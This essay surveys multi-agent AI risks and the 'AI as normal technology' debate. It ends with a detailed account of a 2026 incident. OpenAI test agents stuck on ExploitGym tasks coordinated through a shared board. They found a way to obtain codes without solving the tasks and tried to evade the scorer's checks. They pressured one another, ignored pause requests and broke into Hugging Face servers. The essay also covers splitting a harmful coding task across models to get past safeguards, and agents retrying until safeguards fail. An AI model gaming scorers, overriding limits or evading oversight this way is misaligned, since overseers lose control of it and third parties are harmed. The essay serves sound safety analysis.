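Economists have long studied information asymmetries and problems of trust. A buyer who can't check a used car may refuse a sale that would have benefited both sides, and two AI agents can fail to agree for the same reason. The ability to make binding promises may help, but it also lets agents make binding threats. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The threat was credible because there would be little chance to call off the launch once the system had been triggered.

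Multi-agent security concerns attacks on groups of agents and attacks that groups make possible. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers tried to get AI models to write deliberately vulnerable code. Single models succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. The researchers then split the work, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model with strict safeguards and the plainly harmful parts to a weaker model without them. The two models together succeeded 43 percent of the time.

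Agents that cheat successfully may slowly become more common, because developers and users keep the agents that do well and discard the others. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate this with a fleet of 100 fishing boats. When a radio message warns of whales, 90 captains turn back, and the 10 who carry on return with the only catch. Next time, fewer captains may turn back. Bariach and Law compare this to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which no authority enforces rules. They use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose joint behaviour remains unpredictable even if each agent is aligned, meaning that it acts on human values.

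Bariach and Law give two reasons why aligning each model is not enough. Aligned agents may not form an aligned collective, and some agents in any environment will be badly aligned or deliberately harmful. The fishing story supports only the second reason, since whales were harmed only because ten captains ignored the warning. The Amazon programs are better evidence that individually harmless parts can form a harmful system.

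### Network effects

A network consists of nodes, such as people or power stations, and the connections between them. Its behaviour depends on both the nodes and the pattern of connections. In an electricity grid, for example, the line most likely to bring down the whole network may not be the largest or the most heavily loaded, so engineers who looked only at the load on each line could reinforce the wrong ones.

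Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make networks faster. They also expect networks to become larger, because software is easy to copy, and more connected, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner. To show how errors build up along a chain, they took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article several times in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and answered the questions from each new version. Its accuracy fell from about 96 percent at first to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite.

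On average, each rewrite lost about 6 percent of the correct answers in the previous version. An editor who compared only those two versions might well have accepted the rewrite. The experiment probably overstates the problem for current models, which make fewer such mistakes. But small losses add up over a long chain. If each rewrite preserved 99 percent of the correct answers, accuracy would fall below 60 percent after 47 rewrites. Few articles go through 47 human editors, but agents could easily pass a text along that many times.

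An error can also multiply in a cascade, where each failed part causes others to fail. If every agent with a malicious instruction passes it to one new agent in each round, the number of affected agents doubles each time, and a single agent can lead to more than a million after 20 rounds. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which one doctored image spread at a rapidly accelerating rate through up to a million agents.

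### Destabilising dynamics

Agents that adapt to one another can make a system unstable even if every message they exchange is accurate. Each of the Amazon programs read its rival's price correctly, but together they formed a feedback loop, in which the output of a system comes back as its input.

Feedback also played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading volume rose to almost eight times its level in the same period the day before. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies concluded high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. The crash is therefore stronger evidence that automated trading can amplify a disturbance than that it can create one.

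In Q-learning, a standard learning method, a program estimates how good each action is and revises those estimates from experience. A program that learns alone will settle on the best course of action under fairly modest conditions. When several programs with different goals learn together, they can go round in cycles and never settle, because each keeps adjusting to changes in the others.

Such cycles can defeat a system's purpose even when they are harmless in themselves. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Researchers found that automatic bidding programs may not settle on those bids, in which case the same rules no longer do what the auction's designers chose them for.

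In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the outcome. Mathematical studies of simple learning programs suggest that chaos can become the norm as the number of programs rises. Most of these studies concern small, abstract games, so they are a reason to look for chaos among AI agents but don't show that it is common. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems when they wrote in early 2025.

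### Emergent agency

Hammond and colleagues use "emergent agency" for the possibility that a group of AI systems will acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has, much as a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. They imagine combining three specialised programs, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that works out how to make them. Together, these programs might repeatedly test and improve dangerous compounds that none of them could have designed alone.

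It is less obvious what it means for a group to have a goal. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In their example, each moderation program on a social network only tries to keep users interested or to remove unwanted posts, but together the programs might steadily push users towards certain political opinions. An observer could predict the system's behaviour better by treating it as if that were its goal.

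This is the least well supported part of the catalogue. Hammond and colleagues call it speculative, and it is the only risk factor they give no case study for. They mention simple robots that built structures without central direction, as termites do, but those robots posed no danger. In the experiment with vulnerable code, people had planned how to divide the work, so the combined ability came from their planning rather than emerging from the group.

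### What "hive mind" can mean

When people call a swarm a "hive mind", they may mean that its agents share weights, messages or goals. Agents can share one of these without the others, and each type of sharing leads to a different kind of failure.

A model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust during training to change how it responds. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued for several years that digital minds have an advantage over human ones because they can share weights. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes thousands of identical copies of a model studying different data. Each copy works out how its own data should change the weights, and all of them then adopt the average change, so each benefits from data it has never seen. For example, if one of two copies calculates that a weight should rise by 0.03 and the other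 that it should fall by 0.01, both raise it by 0.01.

People can't do this, because nobody can copy the connections in a teacher's brain into a pupil's. They have to use language, which is much slower. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. That is about as much data as 40 million pages of plain text, although much of it may be redundant. In the abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he calls digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information.

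Hinton is describing how models learn in training. After a company releases a model, its weights usually stay fixed, so if one copy discovers something while working for a customer, the other copies don't automatically learn it. They do have the same flaws, however, so an input that causes one copy to fail may cause them all to fail. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail at once because they share a flaw or a dependency. The copies can fail this way without communicating, so disconnecting them from one another wouldn't help, but using a variety of models might.

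Agents can also share messages, as OpenAI's agents did during the July 2026 security tests. The essay *AI: the swarm is here* emphasises that those agents needed no commander or common consciousness. They could leave information on a shared message board for others to use later, much as ants leave scent trails. Discoveries, mistakes and malicious instructions can all spread this way within seconds, so the characteristic failure is a cascade. Cutting the connections between agents would help here, but using different models might not, because one model can accept a false report from another.

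Agents with different weights and no direct contact can still share a goal, which a person may have given them. *AI swarms could fake public consensus*, from City St George's, describes a warning from an international group of researchers that fleets of AI-driven personas could infiltrate online communities and make an opinion look popular. Such a swarm does what its operator wants and harms other people, so making the agents more reliable would make the problem worse.

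Similarity between AI agents can substitute for communication. An agent that knows it is dealing with a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so if it cooperates, the copy will too. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists defend this reasoning. It could help agents avoid pointless conflicts, but it could also help them collude without communicating, and monitoring their messages would not reveal this collusion.

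### General intelligence from many narrow agents

Mohammed Gharbawi, who works on financial technology at the Bank of England, extends the idea of a hive mind to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the bank's staff blog, he suggests that AGI could arise gradually from many specialised agents rather than arrive as a single powerful system. This would resemble the way a brain's intelligence arises from neurons that have none individually.

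If so, regulators might not notice, because they would be looking for one remarkable model, and tests of individual agents would miss an ability that only the group had. Gharbawi adds that it would be hard to assign legal responsibility for harm that no single agent had caused. He also sees advantages in a distributed system, which has no single point of failure and lets its operators replace one agent without disturbing the rest.

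The comparison with brains and ant colonies shows that general abilities can arise from simple parts, but it gives little evidence of how likely this is among AI agents. Natural selection shaped neurons to work together because an animal survives or dies as a whole. Agents that belong to rival companies have no comparable history, and their owners often want them to compete. Gharbawi acknowledges that parts of the system might develop incompatible goals. He replies that human societies manage similar conflicts through norms and institutions. They do, but those institutions took centuries to build. He also grants that his existing examples, such as systems that coordinate traffic lights, lack the agency that general intelligence requires.

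### Whether these failures need AI

Critics can fairly object that the Amazon case did not require AI, since two multiplications were enough to cause it. It is nevertheless listed in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems. Cascades are also older than AI agents. *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes a program that a graduate student released in November 1988, which copied itself from computer to computer. Within a day it had infected some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

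Markets and bureaucracies also have emergent failures. In a bank run, each depositor sensibly tries to withdraw money before the others do, and together they can ruin a bank that would otherwise have paid them all. Two government offices can each refuse to issue a certificate until the applicant has one from the other. Hammond and colleagues say the risk factors they identify are not specific to AI.

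The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an agent as a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to choose its next step. This is a useful corrective to talk of swarms and machine societies, but it doesn't refute the claim about networks. That claim doesn't depend on agents being mysterious, and the Amazon programs were much simpler than agents.

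Supporters of the view can concede that the mechanisms are old and argue that AI agents make them harder to control, partly because the agents act quickly. At the rate Eisen observed, the Amazon programs would need 51 rounds to raise a price from $135 to more than $23 million. At one round a day, that takes about seven weeks, which leaves plenty of time for somebody to notice, but at one round a second it takes less than a minute. Ordinary software can also be fast, however. The trading programs of 2010 acted much faster than most current AI agents, which may take several seconds over each step. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices move too sharply.

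Another reason is the number of agents involved. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, though this limit is a rough judgment, and he wants governments to ban large swarms. He notes that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might affect each other, while 10,000 form nearly 50 million. A company with 10,000 employees has just as many pairs, but it copes because most pairs never interact. Similarly, a large swarm with few connections could be easier to oversee than a small one in which every agent can contact every other.

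The most persuasive reason is that AI agents can take a much wider range of actions than earlier programs. A program that can only change a price can fail in only a few ways, and an engineer who knows the rules of two such programs can calculate what they will do together. The 1988 Morris worm could use only the methods its author had written into it. An AI agent can look for new weaknesses, combine known techniques and try something else when one fails. Nobody can list in advance everything that two such agents might do to each other, a condition Perrow called interactive complexity.

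People also act in open-ended ways, which is why markets and bureaucracies surprise their designers. But people are slow compared with software, and an organisation can't copy them. Hammond and colleagues point out that teams of human hackers can adapt but have to coordinate at human speed, while networks of hijacked computers are fast but follow fixed strategies. AI agents could be both fast and adaptable. If they are, safeguards that depend on slow opponents or predictable software will work less well, even though each type of failure has happened before.

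The causes of these failures may also be harder to find. Both Amazon prices were public, so a biologist could work out the two pricing rules. But when agents from different companies deal with each other, each company may know only its own agent's instructions. Testing the agents together would require competitors to cooperate, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to get in the way. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published their catalogue, has since held a workshop on the problem. In *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, it argues that current rules are not equipped for the risks that arise between systems run by different organisations.

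## The view that AI accidents are ordinary technological accidents

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two computer scientists for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known statement of the third view. It uses the history of earlier industries to argue that AI's dangers are of a familiar kind. Rules have lagged behind new technology before. American steamboat companies in the nineteenth century competed by taking risks with their passengers' lives, and mining and meatpacking companies took similar risks with their workers' lives. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger, and the companies didn't pay for most of the harm. The companies became more careful once governments made them pay for it.

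### What "normal" means

They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to matter about as much. They use the word to reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, which acts on its own and may become superintelligent. Their thesis is a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription to treat it as a tool that people can and should control. They think keeping control of AI requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They leave military AI out of the argument.

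The prediction depends on how long people take to put an invention to use. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, customers adopt them, and organisations rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, and to come most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, institutions will have time to learn from small accidents before large ones are possible.

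Someone can accept one part of the thesis without the others. They could agree that AI is a tool today but doubt that it will remain one, or expect something unprecedented and still think that inspections and liability are the best available response.

### How the thesis treats accidents

On this view, a typical AI accident resembles the failure of a program that Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old patient records, that was an excellent clue because the doctor had already spotted the illness, but it was useless for warning a doctor who hadn't. The mistake was hard to find among so many inputs, but it was a mistake in testing, of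 a kind that better audits can catch.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers and the companies that use AI are mainly responsible for preventing accidents. They expect market forces to give these companies enough incentive in many cases and want regulation to cover the rest. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

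These are only a few companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe social media as an industry where companies competed to build ever more absorbing feeds and neglected safety, while regulators were slow to act. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, but researchers still can't agree on what recommendation algorithms have done to society. Market forces therefore improve safety most when investigators can trace accidents to their cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like cars and others to be like social media.

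Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preventing accidents with methods that engineers already use. A fail-safe returns a system to a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when a measurement passes a limit. Under the security rule of "least privilege", each user or program gets only the access it needs for its task. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor have less faith in requiring a person to approve every action, because the person either starts approving everything or slows the company down so much that a less careful rival outcompetes it.

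They say that when a task requires superhuman speed, engineers are good at automating just the fast parts and leaving people in control of the whole system, as in nuclear reactors. The accident at Three Mile Island shows the weakness of that arrangement, because the automatic pumps came on as designed but the operators reduced their flow.

### Misalignment as a "speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor treat misalignment separately from accidents. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of its developer or user even though nothing in it has broken. They call a catastrophe of this kind by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that its true risk may be zero and research could show this. The asteroid YR4 posed a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a chance of about 2 percent of hitting the Earth in 2032, but whether it would hit was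 already determined, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk in this sense, even if an analyst puts its chance in the next decade at 10 percent, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think research may well show that misalignment is an ordinary technological risk, because organisations give a machine more responsibility only after it has done well with less. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. A cleverer machine might behave well during tests and misbehave once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can look for signs of it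 by examining a model's internal workings and by using other AI systems.

Knowing that a risk is speculative is not enough to decide how much to spend on it. The asteroid was a speculative risk, and astronomers were right to keep watching it. AI also resembles nuclear war more than this account suggests, because the danger depends partly on what companies will build and how much access they will give it, which nobody can measure today. The robot example also assumes that a machine can fail a test without hurting anyone outside the test, and the problem with this assumption became obvious in 2026.

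### What Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position. They wrote that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that controlling AI without aligning it did not even seem "particularly hard". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was still testing them.

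Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also concede that they had underestimated how quickly models could improve at particular skills such as hacking, because they gave too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are.

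The essay proposes a middle ground between two groups that drew opposite lessons from the incident. Most security practitioners saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Many people in AI safety saw a failure of alignment, which they expect to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. The two groups want different remedies. Alignment shapes an agent's aims, while control limits what it can do whatever its aims are. A bank uses both with its cashiers when it tries to hire honest people and also counts the money every evening.

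Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security practitioners that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI didn't use them. But they don't think companies can rely only on what security engineers knew 30 years ago, because more capable agents will require better controls than anyone has now. They agree with the safety community that governments and companies must act urgently, but think extra money will do more good if it goes to control than to alignment. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They also want more research on control, tools that make the results usable, and standards for how AI companies organise themselves so that the tools get used. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, the engineer Haldar also calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would rather read about it in the dry style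 of an air-crash report.

The two still deny that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and want defences against specific dangers instead. Cyberattacks have become an urgent danger because agents can carry them out on their own. They also say the incidents support their prediction that dangerous behaviour will appear early and grow gradually, because the agents became notorious while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

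That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators mostly catch agents that are bad at hiding their actions, and the sample leaves out agents that hid well. Even the agents they caught operated "undetected for weeks", according to Dean Ball of OpenAI.

The concession about testing is also more important than its place in a list suggests. The 2025 argument was reassuring because it placed many steps between a new ability and any harm, which gave people many chances to intervene. An agent that can attack another company from inside a laboratory skips most of those steps. The argument remains plausible for AI's effects on jobs or medicine, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still rely on it for those effects in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. For risks, they now recommend many defences, including alignment, with resilience at the centre.

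### The Morris worm as a precedent

In Perrow's theory of normal accidents, "normal" has the much less reassuring sense that complex technology makes such accidents inevitable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) agrees with Perrow but draws a fairly hopeful lesson, arguing that people should treat the small accidents as a gift.

The precedent is the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old student at Cornell, wrote it only to find out how large the network was. The program checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris made it install itself anyway one time in seven, in case an administrator had faked the answer. That was far too often, and the copies accumulated until the machines could do nothing but run them. Morris considered releasing a second worm to stop the first, but by then he had lost control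 of the situation.

Researchers at Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere took the program apart overnight. They succeeded largely because they knew one another's phone numbers. At a meeting five days later, officials and researchers agreed that somebody should be in charge next time, which led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It began with four part-time workers, some of whom knew nothing about security. Building similar teams around the world took more than 15 years, and much of the world still had none when the Melissa virus struck in 1999. Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who studied the period from 1989 to 2005, concluded that getting strangers to trust one another was harder than dealing with the technology.

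Perrow thought that society might have to redesign or abandon some dangerous systems. The essayist replies that people may reasonably decide that an occasional accident is better than rebuilding everything, especially if they learn from it. The essayist therefore recommends building emergency teams for AI incidents rather than banning whole categories of experiments, and warns that there may not be two decades to build them this time.

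The comparison is useful as a history of institutions but fits Perrow's theory less well. Morris made one large mistake, and software companies had shipped programs with the holes he used. Perrow did not count accidents caused by large, avoidable mistakes as normal accidents. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that known controls would have stopped OpenAI's agents, that accident was also avoidable, and so not normal in Perrow's sense. Both essays compare the incident to familiar events. One treats it as preventable, which makes a stronger case for precautions inside AI companies. The other treats it as a kind of accident that nobody can prevent altogether, which makes a stronger case for emergency teams outside them.

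People could also learn from the worm without suffering much lasting harm, because it clogged computers but didn't destroy their files, and most were working again a day or two later. Learning from accidents is a good policy only if the early ones are small enough to recover from.

### Whether well-run organisations can avoid disaster

If AI accidents are ordinary, the implications depend on how well people can prevent ordinary accidents. Accident researchers have argued about this for 40 years.

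Perrow was pessimistic partly because of a dilemma that Williams and Yampolskiy describe in their 2021 paper on AI failures. Letting the people on the spot make decisions loosens the coupling between an organisation's parts but makes the whole more complex. Running everything from the centre makes the organisation simpler but couples its parts more tightly. Since a large organisation can't do both, it will always have one of the properties that lead to accidents.

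In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts began studying organisations that seemed to escape this dilemma. On an American aircraft carrier, planes land within a minute or so of one another on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, yet serious accidents are rare. Even a junior sailor who sees a problem can stop a landing. High reliability theory, which grew out of this work, holds that such organisations leave decisions to the people on the spot but train them so thoroughly in shared goals and habits that they act much as the centre would want. Williams and Yampolskiy list other common traits, including backup systems, constant practice in simulators, and a reluctance to learn by trial and error.

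The researchers chose these organisations for their good records, so the studies can't show that organisations with bad records lacked the same traits. Some of those records may also be due to luck, since an organisation with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year has a 74 percent chance of avoiding one for 30 years. Carrier crews refined their routines over decades with aircraft that changed slowly, whereas an AI company may replace its main model several times a year and learns a lot by trial and error.

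Dulac, Marais and Leveson think Perrow is too pessimistic about engineering and high reliability theory is too optimistic. They say the theory confuses reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. Leveson has often illustrated the difference with NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because the jolt of its legs unfolding during the descent made sensors signal a landing, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The software responded to the signal as its specification required, so making it more reliable would not have prevented the crash. Likewise, an AI company with disciplined staff could carry out an unsafe plan without error.

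Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile Perrow with the high reliability researchers by considering what happens over time. They start from a common picture of safety in which each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that slowly move. An accident happens when the holes line up, which they eventually will, though perhaps not within the organisation's lifetime. The greater danger is that while nothing goes wrong, people find quicker ways to do their jobs and gradually stop following the written procedures. Scott Snook called this "practical drift" in his study of a 1994 accident over northern Iraq, in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. Each unit's habits had worked well enough until the units suddenly had to depend on one another.

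On this account, both theories can be right about the same organisation at different times, and a long safe period can help cause the next accident. This implies that inspectors of AI companies should watch what staff actually do, because the written safety policy may no longer describe how the company works.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, an approach that doesn't require deciding whether accidents are inevitable. Somebody or something gives commands, a process responds, and information about the process comes back. An analyst examines each command and asks how it could lead to a loss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this method to AI to help the people who run such systems find the causes of a loss of control.

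For example, suppose an engineer can pause an AI agent. The standard method lists four ways the pause command could be unsafe. The engineer might not pause the agent when it is doing harm. Pausing might itself do harm, if the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records. The pause might come too late, or it might end too soon. The analyst then looks for causes of each possibility. Perhaps the engineer sees only a summary that the agent wrote. The engineer would then be in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island, who had a misleading valve light.

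An analyst can find that kind of weakness years before an accident. *Engineering a safer world*, an online essay that applies Leveson's ideas to AI, therefore describes loss of control more as a process that unfolds over time than as a single decisive moment. This is the most useful form of the view that AI accidents are ordinary, because people can use it to decide where to look for weaknesses.

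### Hazards that look for gaps

All of these theories come from industries whose hazards don't pursue goals. At Three Mile Island, for example, cooling water escaped through a valve that had stuck open. An AI agent, by contrast, may look for weaknesses in its safeguards, because a safeguard that blocks its goal is an obstacle to get past.

Until recently there was little sign of this. Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures. The AI itself could have been called malicious in only two. One was a computer-controlled opponent that exploited a bug in a video game, and the other was a group of programs that kept undoing one another's edits on Wikipedia. Five years later, in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) describes AI systems that hack other systems on their own, without malice,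 as a growing problem. Schneier, a security expert, wrote about the possibility in 2021, when it was mostly science fiction, and considers it potentially the most destabilising form of AI hacking.

Safeguards that make a random accident very unlikely may barely delay an agent that can keep trying. Suppose a system has four independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. A random fault will get past all four at once one time in 10,000. But an agent that can retry each safeguard, and keep its place after getting past it, needs about ten attempts for each, or about 40 altogether.

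Newport doubts that agents intend anything. He thinks the reasons they write down are probably stories made up afterwards from phrases in their training data, and he points out that the great majority of highly capable AI systems are predictable and controllable. He may well be right about the reasons, but the objection requires only that an agent keeps trying until something works. An agent can do this without ill will, just as a chess program can find an undefended piece without any.

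A better reply is that other professions have long dealt with hazards that adapt. Security engineers assume that an attacker will study their defences and try again, so they make failed attempts costly. A cash machine keeps the card after a few wrong guesses. If the first failed attempt stops the agent in the example and alerts somebody, the agent has to get past all four safeguards at the first try, and its chance is 1 in 10,000 again. (With 10,000 agents, however, one would get through on average.)

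Doctors use similar arithmetic against tuberculosis, whose bacteria can become resistant to drugs. If one bacterium in a million resists one drug and one in a million resists another, only about one in a trillion resists both. A patient with hundreds of millions of bacteria is likely to carry some that resist each drug, but probably none that resist both. Doctors therefore give several drugs together. If they gave one at a time, the bacteria could become resistant to each in turn, just as the agent gets past the safeguards one by one.

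It is uncertain how far this experience applies to AI agents. Bacteria adapt without understanding the treatment, while an agent may be able to read about the controls on it. Human attackers can do that too, but they get tired and fear prison, and most start without access to the system they are attacking, whereas an agent starts with passwords its owner has given it. But an agent's developer can run it through the same situation a thousand times, look at its internal workings and switch it off, which a bank cannot do with a burglar. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that these advantages will be enough if companies and governments invest in control, though that is a demanding condition.

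The number of people running agents makes the condition harder to meet. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares every organisation that gives agents passwords, tools and network access to the owner of a small chemical plant, whose mistakes can affect strangers. But governments license and inspect chemical plants, which are expensive to build and easy to find, whereas any small business can set up an agent in an afternoon, so the risk is less ordinary than the comparison makes it sound.

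The objection shows that reactor safety cannot simply be applied to AI. It does not show that AI needs an entirely new science, because security engineering already has much of what accident theory lacks. Even so, Schneier and others in security engineering are worried.

### How much the word "normal" still says

If steamboats, social media, electricity and reactors are all normal, it is hard to think of a technology that isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to admitting this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological" and that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". They say they are only asking people to treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

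But people have treated those technologies in very different ways. Early car makers had almost no responsibility for safety, while a company that wants to build a reactor needs a licence before it begins. A regulator who accepts that AI is normal still doesn't know which approach to copy. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" doesn't even suit the future Narayanan describes. In that future, AI gradually takes over a large share of the work people now do, which would be a highly abnormal change however slowly it came.

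Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects on political grounds. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues that the word "normal" encourages people to accept AI as the next step in inevitable progress, when they could refuse it. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book called much of AI "snake oil", and asks what has changed, since she thinks AI still doesn't work as advertised. Many AI systems now do work very well, and her charge of inevitability is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expressly reject the idea that technology determines its own course. But she is right that "normal" sounds like advice to get used to something.

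At least part of the thesis is testable, since its claim about deployment proved wrong in July 2026. The claim that matters most now is that good controls can contain a capable agent whatever it is trying to do. The case of OpenAI's agents did not properly test this claim because, by Kapoor and Narayanan's account, the company hadn't installed the controls. Agents that repeatedly got past well-designed controls at a careful company would be much stronger evidence against it.

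## The 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test of the three views

The incident that led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their argument also bears on the other two views, and it is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report on it on August 26, 2026. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

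### A test with impossible tasks

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each of its 898 tasks hides a secret code, and the agent is supposed to use the flaw to reach it. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. On July 7, its researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

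The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks had no solution because the flaw doesn't lead to the code. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. About 95 percent of the agents in the later attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most came to this message board because they were stuck. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed there.

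Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the secret codes without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these codes and passed. But they had read the published paper on the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how an agent had got its code. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, but the agents spent the next several days trying to get round such a check. According to OpenAI, their efforts did not improve their scores.

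### How the agents divided the work

One agent soon took charge of much of this effort. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger budget, so the first agent sent it a file of findings and let it take over. While the new coordinator was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often handed parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

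Some agents looked for weaknesses in the systems around them, some searched for passwords, and some mainly organised the others. They also developed rules that let an agent post HOLD to ask the others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a plan. On July 9, one agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently. By July 13, the agents had sent more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes.

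The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Other agents ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work.

The agents got past the barriers around them, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, most of them looking for clues about the scorer. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them, but it is unclear what that process was. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

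### Why agents risked their own tasks

The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so an agent working alone could never see how the scorer behaved. With the message board, an agent could volunteer for an experiment that would send the others information about the scorer after the volunteer had stopped. The volunteer gained nothing, and a mistake could ruin its score.

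Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had already seen a code obtained by cheating, and wrote that the scorer would disqualify them for it. Recruiters looked for and pressured agents who were in this position or had little budget left. One agent that had agreed to a risky test tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent's score was already worthless and that the result would help hundreds of others, and the agent apparently went ahead.

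OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. It teaches its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks the habit carried over to channels it had not approved. In rare cases, agents found such channels on their own and training rewarded them for it.

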